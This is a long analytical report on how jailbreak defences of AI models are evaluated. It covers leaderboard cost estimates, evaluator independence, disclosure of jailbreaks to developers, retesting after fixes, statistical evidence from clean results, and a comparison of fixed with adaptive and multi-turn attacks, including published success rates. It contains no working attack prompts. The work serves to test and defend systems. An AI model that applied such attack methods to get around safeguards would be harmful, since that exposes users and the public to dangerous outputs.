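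Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it replaced W with 3, by the rule of three, to get a lower limit on the cost. The resulting $14,200 is hard to reconcile with the formula, because it is the same with or without screening, while screening cuts the estimated cost for Grok and Gemini by a factor of 5 to 11. The published figures fit a calculation in which almost every variant passes the screen and gets the full 103-request test. If almost none passed, as seems likely for the two strongest models, the formula would give about 8/103 of that, or $1,100. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but the test would then show a cost gap of roughly ten- to twentyfold, whereas FAR.AI reports "over a hundredfold".

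Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different screens, thresholds and sample sizes. Gemini's median cost over the five domains ranged from $285 to $979 depending on the size of the screen, and was $3,300 without a screen. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini every time, and the other two models always stayed at the lower limit. The models' order by cost is therefore much more reliable than the dollar amounts. Those amounts also include only the companies' charges for using the models, whereas a real attacker would have to build the toolkit first and might lose the account before finding anything.

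## What makes an evaluator independent

A company that hires an outside evaluator can still control most of what determines the result. For example, it may choose the attacks or withhold an unfavourable report. Asking who makes each decision is therefore more useful than asking whether the evaluator is independent overall.

| Decision | Risk if the developer makes it |
|---|---|
| Which attacks to run | It picks attacks that it has already dealt with |
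| Who holds the prompts | Its engineers train or tune the defence on them |
| What counts as a failure | It sets the bar where its own system passes |
| How to judge responses | It scores doubtful answers as refusals |
| Who pays | The evaluator goes easy on a customer it wants to keep |
| What to publish | Bad results never appear |

These decisions matter even when the developer is honest. A company that calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on every target question may report none, while an evaluator who applies FAR.AI's 75% threshold to the same responses may report several.

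A developer who controls which results are published can mislead readers even if every evaluator does honest work. Suppose a defence lets through 10% of attacks, and its developer commissions five tests of 100 attack prompts each. The lowest of the five measured rates will typically be around 6.5%, by chance. If the developer publishes only that test, the defence will appear to let through about a third fewer attacks than it does. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, includes pre-registration, in which evaluators record their plan before the test. Pre-registration makes selective reporting easier to spot, provided the record is public and covers all five tests.

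### What developers know that outsiders don't

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They have studied which harms their model could help with, they see what people try on their products, and they can switch off one layer of a defence to test another. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says outside assessment can complement this work by confirming a company's claims, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise. Some of the evidence also has to stay confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

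These are reasons to give evaluators more information, which a developer can do without keeping control of the decisions. It can share its threat model and a sample of real attacks, then let the evaluator add other attacks, decide what counts as passing and publish the results.

A test limited to the developer's priorities can also make a system look safer than it is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took about five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests that its safeguards targeted, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The company may have been right to guard against biological misuse first, but a test of biological requests alone would have revealed little about the rest of the system.

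### Money, jobs and future access

Many evaluators are small organisations that could come to depend on the companies they test. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also warn about evaluators who own shares in those companies or later take jobs there. They draw a comparison with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

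The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has proposed minimum rules for evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) bars AI companies from owning or governing the evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making payment depend on its findings. It also requires that the evaluator keep full editorial control. A separate Forum standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

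Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses its funding in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. The policy bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouses or their dependants have a significant financial interest in that developer.

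Transluce's funding disclosure is unusually detailed, but it counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. Someone who left a month earlier with a large shareholding would not appear in the percentages. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly argues that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and overlooks recent employment and pending job offers.

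An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. This doesn't prove that anyone has softened a result, but the incentive is hard to address through disclosure because the company need not pay or promise anything. A contract that guarantees access for several years, whatever the findings, would help, as would doing part of the testing through the public interface, which requires no invitation.

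### Four evaluators and their ties

FAR.AI chose the attacks for its leaderboard, set the 75% bar, built the judge and had its own staff check it. According to the author note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), FAR.AI also tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments including the EU's AI Office. The acknowledgements in the leaderboard report list the two companies that supplied subject experts, but no funder.

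OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. This doesn't suggest favouritism, because all the models faced the same pool of attacks and Anthropic's did equally well. But FAR.AI's earlier work for OpenAI may have taught the company what kinds of attack FAR.AI tends to use, and that could improve its score even if FAR.AI treated every company alike. A leaderboard can deal with this by listing the developers for whom the evaluator has done private testing.

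Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the test items private and, by their own account, publish every result. Some attacks come from public contests that hide the models' names from participants. According to the news site iAfrica, citing a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

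Gray Swan also sells to the developers it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announces a $40 million investment and describes products that find and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems. The company therefore has reasons to please existing customers and to alarm potential ones. Selling protection to a developer would probably count as "other significant commercial business" under the Forum's conditions, though those apply to embedded evaluators, not public trackers.

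Gray Swan tests models made by Nvidia, its partner in developing 12 safety benchmarks that Gray Swan is releasing. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in the prompt-injection test, with a 94.3% chance of compromise within 15 attacks. That result is evidence against crude favouritism, but a partner can also influence which weaknesses a benchmark measures. The tracker's changelog for 2 December lists another result for the same model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". If that version includes Gray Swan's own protection, Gray Swan is evaluating its own product.

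Nvidia was also a partner in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which compares several Nvidia guardrails with their competitors. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but doesn't explain what Nvidia contributed or whether Nvidia paid. The best protection against bias is that readers can repeat the test, because all three datasets are public and Artificial Analysis discloses every instruction it gave the guardrails.

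Repeating the test doesn't remove the effect of its design choices. ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, accounts for 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts but only a third of the headline score, because Artificial Analysis weights the three datasets equally. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuardTest, another of the datasets, and WildGuard, one of the tested guardrails, so the test is external for Nvidia's products but not for WildGuard.

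AISI has no products to sell, but it works closely with the developers it tests. Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix the weaknesses. An evaluator that helped repair a defence is partly judging its own work in the next test, so a different team should do at least some of the retesting. Still, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried by the time of Davies's talk, and he said so publicly.

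### What different kinds of access permit

FAR.AI used only the companies' public interfaces. Such a test needs no special permission and measures the system as an attacker would meet it, with every layer switched on. But the evaluator cannot remove the guardrail for comparison or see how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

Guardrail scores provide some of that missing information. For example, two guardrails might each block 95 of 100 attacks at a threshold of 0.5, but one scores all 95 above 0.9 while the other scores 40 of them between 0.5 and 0.55. The two would look identical through the public interface, but a small change in wording might get many of those 40 attacks past the second guardrail. Developers have good reason not to show the scores to everyone, because attackers could use them to tell whether they were getting closer.

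Access before release gives the company time to fix what the evaluator finds. It also allows comparisons that outsiders cannot make. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers to compare successive versions of a model and different arrangements of its safeguards. But the company may change the system again before launch, so the evaluator should repeat a sample of the attacks on the released product.

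Embedded evaluators get the deepest access. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Deeper access also gives an evaluator more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

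#### Terms of use and account bans

Even ordinary access carries risks for testers. Trying to extract harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say safe-harbour promises, which protect good-faith security researchers from legal action, may not cover jailbreaks. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted stronger protections of this kind for AI evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

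A ban can also distort the result. Suppose a company suspends the tester's account after 300 of 1,000 attack prompts. Counting the other 700 as refusals would credit the filters with stopping attacks that never reached them. Leaving them out ignores the suspension, which is itself a defence, at least against attackers who can't easily open another account. The evaluator can report the success rate before the suspension and, separately, the number of prompts that triggered it. If the company exempts the tester's account from suspension, the test can finish, but it no longer measures that defence.

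### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

An evaluator who finds a working jailbreak needs to tell the model's developer without telling attackers. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that this is harder than it should be. They found concrete reporting routes for jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require researchers who report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies then grade the reports by criteria that the researchers can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

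Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Secrecy agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because it is unclear whether the finder may warn the others. Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 avoids this. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

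Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit secrecy agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could always inform governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for severity, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for a wide range of harms.
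- Share jailbreak data and remedies with other developers.

A later stage of the proposal would create an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. The companies would get a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988.

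Under the proposal, developers would no longer decide how serious a jailbreak is or whether the public hears about it. Google objects that these problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If Google is right about the harder cases, a jailbreak could still work when the deadline passes, and even a general description of it might then help attackers.

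A clearinghouse would also hold unfixed jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an obvious target for theft. Developers would fund its bounties, although a shared fund would give each company less influence than a direct contract. FAR.AI would probably benefit from better reporting channels, since finding jailbreaks is its business, but researchers without its contacts would benefit more.

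### Publishing the test or keeping it private

Other researchers can find wrong labels, near-duplicates and obsolete attacks in a public test set. But developers can also train on it, which makes later scores unreliable, and attackers can copy the attacks that work. UK AISI describes the balance between openness about methods and limiting the spread of concerning capabilities as an open question. Evaluators can strike this balance in several ways.

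Knight and colleagues wrote more than 1,010 attack prompts for FORTRESS but made only 500 public. Readers can inspect the public prompts, and a much better score on them than on the private ones suggests that a developer has trained on them. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, which a random split would ensure on average. Even then, with 500 prompts in each set and a true failure rate of 20%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 5 points.

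To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send its prompts to the developer's servers, including any it keeps from the public, and the developer may store them. Unless the developer agrees not to, the evaluator can't rely on the private prompts being unseen after the first test.

An evaluator can delay release by publishing the scores at once and the prompts a year or two later. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file at the start, a short code that changes if the file does, so that readers can later check that nobody altered the prompts. But any mistakes stay hidden while people are relying on the results, and some jailbreaks may never be safe to release because they still work on open models that people have already downloaded.

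Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public report but offer the full version to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers who apply for it. Those groups can therefore check the attacks, but other readers have to take the findings on trust. Developers can also use the full report to improve their defences, as FAR.AI intends, so the same attacks will be a weaker test in the next evaluation.

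FAR.AI calls its current set of attacks version 1.0 and plans to revise it as attacks and defences change. New attacks keep the test useful but make scores from different versions hard to compare. An evaluator can solve this by running both versions on the same model at the same time. If the model fails 10% of the old test and 25% of the new one, a later failure rate of 20% on the new test is an improvement, even though it is higher than the 10% on the old test.

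For attacks that could help someone build a weapon, a sensible approach is to publish a redacted report, give a few outside checkers full access, and use new private prompts for each version. Tests of milder harms can be much more open.

### Retesting after a fix

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, rerunning the reported prompts shows only that those prompts no longer work. The invented figures below show three fixes that all pass this check. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless requests the system refuses.

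| Test material | Before the fix | Wording blocked | Whole format blocked | Weakness repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompts | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Same technique, new wording | 80% | 76% | 2% | 5% |
| Related techniques | 60% | 60% | 58% | 15% |
| Harmless requests using the technique | 2% | 2% | 85% | 4% |

An evaluator can reword a published attack to check whether a company has blocked only the reported text. A company that blocks everything in a certain format, such as all encoded messages, passes this test, but its model refuses most harmless requests in that format and remains vulnerable to related techniques. A real repair lowers success rates for the whole group of related techniques without causing many extra refusals.

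The evaluator needs prompts that the company hasn't seen. An evaluator with 40 working versions of an attack can report a random 20 and keep the rest for the retest. If none of the 20 unseen versions works, the true success rate for such versions is probably below 15%. The company should still get a full description of the technique, because withholding it to get a cleaner test would leave users exposed. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it deliberately held some attacks back, and these could supply unseen prompts.

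Retests should also cover other subjects. FAR.AI found ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks or more in the other four domains. This looks more like added protection for biology than a fix for the underlying jailbreak techniques, although a different model could also explain it, and there is no evidence that SpaceXAI was responding to FAR.AI's findings.

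### What current rules ask for

According to Koivula and Tlaie, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when companies need an independent assessment. What counts as independent is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces an advisory, non-binding report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

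Executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could arguably keep that promise by having an auditor review its procedures, without anyone trying to jailbreak its models.

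## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt

If a faithful copy of a published attack gets a defended system to give harmful help, the system has a weakness. Later tests cannot overturn that finding if a person has checked the response and the attack has worked a second time. If the attack fails, a different attack may still work.

An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose an adaptive attacker could break half of all systems. Those systems would still pass a certain set of fixed attacks 80% of the time, while the systems that could withstand the attacker would always pass. After a pass, the probability that the attacker could break the system falls only from 50% to

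0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%

After a failure, it rises to 100%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The majority of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero against fixed or weaker attacks. A high proportion of breakable systems may well pass a test that uses only fixed attacks.

### How much a clean result proves

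Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test without failures should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the system gives harmful help on a share p of the test prompts, or it does so on only half that share. If n prompts produce no failures, the evaluator multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

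With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds shift about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the result is weak evidence. A system with that failure rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

The table shows how many prompts without a failure it takes to shift the odds by a given factor.

| Shift towards the lower rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
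|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The shift in odds an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but much too small for rare ones.

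Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which seems to contradict the asymmetry between passing and failing. At p = 1%, the two hypotheses predict about five and about three failures in 520 prompts. One failure is fewer than either predicts, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, while no failures favour it by a factor of 14. This is correct for estimating how often a system fails. But as Kaur acknowledges, one confirmed failure is enough to show that someone can get the harmful help, and a clean result barely matters to that question. For a jailbreak defence, whether a universal jailbreak exists usually matters more than how often an average prompt succeeds.

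#### Where the premises are weak

The formula treats the prompts as independent trials, but prompts built with the same technique aren't independent, and Kaur recommends adjusting for this. The failure rates are also assumptions. Kaur warns that the exact percentages depend on them, though the contrast between common and rare harms doesn't.

The most troublesome assumption in jailbreak tests is that the test prompts resemble what the system will meet in use. Kaur points out that if they don't, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Attackers deliberately make the assumption false, because they keep looking until they find something the defence doesn't stop. Adding more test prompts of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

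#### Counting adaptive attacks

The same reasoning works for adaptive attacks if the evaluator counts whole campaigns instead of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak system, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is weak by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts do when p = 0.1%. If q₀ is 85%, the campaign breaks nearly every defence, and even five failed campaigns shift the odds less than eightfold. Kaur chose these values for illustration and did not measure them.

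An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last answer, has run one trial, and counting the prompts as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. To estimate q₁, the evaluator must run the same kind of campaign against a system known to be weak. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed on them. An undefended model is a poor reference because it is easier to break than a weakly defended one, which makes the estimate of q₁ too high. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because the evaluator needs a system they already have good reason to consider acceptable.

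### Cisco's comparison of prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models. These are some of the success rates:

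| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

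The models ranked considerably differently on single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it less often than against any of the other 14 models. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could easily choose the wrong model for a product that holds long conversations.

The Amazon results also show that the multi-turn and single-prompt tests differed in more than the attacker's ability to adapt. An attacker who can adapt can start with the fixed prompt and stop if it works, so with the same requests and the same way of counting, the best adaptive attack can't do worse than the best fixed one. The tests may have differed, for example, in the requests, the methods or the unit counted as an attack. Conley and Chang break down the two sets of results by different lists of subjects and do not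 report matching the requests. The multi-turn attackers seem to have missed weaknesses in the Amazon models that fixed prompts exposed.

The multi-turn figures are less precise than the total of 6,986 attacks suggests, because those attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. If each conversation counts as one trial, the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro grows from about 4 points to about 9. A change of 55 points is still far larger than that margin, but the order of the seven models with multi-turn rates between 11% and 17% could be due to chance. The study also reuses success labels from an earlier process without rechecking them.

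Cisco argues in its announcement that security has to move outside the model, and it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells a product for that purpose. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. This is plausible, but the study excluded products with added filters, so it provides no evidence about how much such filters help.

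### Turns and adaptation are different variables

The messages in a multi-turn attack can be fixed in advance, as with FAR.AI's scripted follow-ups. An attack can also adapt without a second turn if a program rewrites each refused prompt and sends it in a new conversation. Cisco compared single fixed prompts with adaptive conversations, so its results can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of adaptation.

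*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts making the same harmful requests, and that this advantage grew with the number of turns. In the subjects where single prompts worked worst, six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. However, a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the number of turns may not explain the whole increase.

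The number of tries and the choice of judge matter too. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts. Finally, they counted a success under this limit only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

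| Attack | When it writes its prompts | Original settings | Ten exchanges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | In advance | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | In advance | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | During the conversation | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | During the conversation | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

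Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD falls from second place to last. The two attacks that do best under equal conditions both write each prompt after seeing the conversation so far, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain their success. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the attacks that plan in advance can also revise a prompt after it fails.

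For these reasons, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not directly compare published multi-turn success rates. It recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the defence, and whether each trial starts with a fresh conversation. Evaluators should also state whether one harmful answer counts as success or the model has to complete the whole task.

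### Random and expert-built attacks at FAR.AI

FAR.AI's leaderboard provides some evidence that fixed attacks can identify weak areas without much skill. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of their random and expert-built variants on Grok and Gemini in five domains, which gives ten pairs of model and domain. Ranking the ten pairs by each search gave a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Without ties, this statistic is

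ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n·(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth and so on through ten places would give 0.94, so 0.93 means very close agreement.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not find new kinds of weakness. An evaluator without a skilled red-teamer may therefore need only a random search to find which domains need attention. The result doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would find the same weak points, because both searches used the same building blocks and neither adapted to the target. Both would miss any weakness that none of the building blocks can reach.

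Ten pairs from two models are also a small sample, and part of the agreement may come from one model being weaker overall. If all five Grok results ranked above all five Gemini results in both searches, ρ would average about 0.76 even with the domains in random order within each model. The correlation also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which neither search found a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues say adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress, and they plan to add these methods to later versions. Adaptive testing could therefore change the two best results on the leaderboard the most.

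### What fixed attacks do better

A fixed set of attacks gives every system the same inputs, so differences in the results don't depend on how hard an attacker tried. But identical inputs aren't enough for a fair comparison. For instance, a shared judge may make more mistakes on one model than on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety. According to Kaur's summary, it concludes that the conditions for valid comparison are rarely met.

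Fixed attacks are particularly good for regression testing, or checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. Suppose that, in a set of 500 prompts, a new version fails to block 8 that the old version blocked, and blocks none that the old version missed. The attack success rate has risen by only 1.6 points, but if changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. Adaptive attacks would use different prompts on the two versions, so the evaluator couldn't compare them prompt by prompt.

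Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release if the success rate for any of the most effective techniques or riskiest subjects rises by more than 3 points. They chose this threshold because the largest margin of error for a whole model was 2.11 points. A single technique has a larger margin because it is tested with fewer prompts. With 100 different prompts in each test and a success rate near 37.5%, chance alone could produce a difference of 13 points. Reusing the same prompts and counting how many verdicts changed would make the rule more reliable.

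Fixed attacks are also cheaper to run than adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) limited its adaptive tests to 40 vulnerable cases per model because running every attack on every case would have been too expensive. Choosing vulnerable cases is a sensible way to look for failures, but the attack success rate on them probably overstates the rate on the full set.

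Fixed attacks can also set a minimum bar. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks it covers can reliably draw harmful help in its five domains. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but failing it shows that a developer hasn't put state-of-the-art defences in place. They argue that other developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, and the results for Anthropic and OpenAI support this by showing that the bar is achievable. The bar is still low, because a technique that works on 60% of requests is dangerous but falls short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, and a developer could pass by training only against the listed building blocks.

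### Using fixed attacks first

An evaluator can combine the two kinds of test as follows:

1. Run the fixed set, including harmless controls. If the system fails badly, report the weaknesses and wait for repairs before paying for adaptive attacks.
2. Give several attackers the same budget and let them adapt. Each should start afresh, without seeing the others' work, so that their campaigns count as separate trials.
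3. Run the same kind of campaign against a weakly defended reference system, to find out how often it succeeds there.
4. Turn confirmed successes into reusable tests and add them to the fixed set for later versions, as Timm and colleagues recommend for red-team findings.

Suppose a campaign breaks the weak reference system 60% of the time and would break an acceptable system 10% of the time. If five independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the tested system is weak fall by a factor of

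(0.9 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 58

This applies to attackers with similar skills and budgets. A more skilled attacker, or one with much more time, could still succeed.

A developer should test its system against both the fixed set and adaptive attackers, even if the system withstands one of them. The fixed set is still needed after adaptive testing because adaptive attackers may not try every old technique. Tests taken from successful attacks on one system are best kept for later versions of that system, since they would bias a comparison with its competitors.
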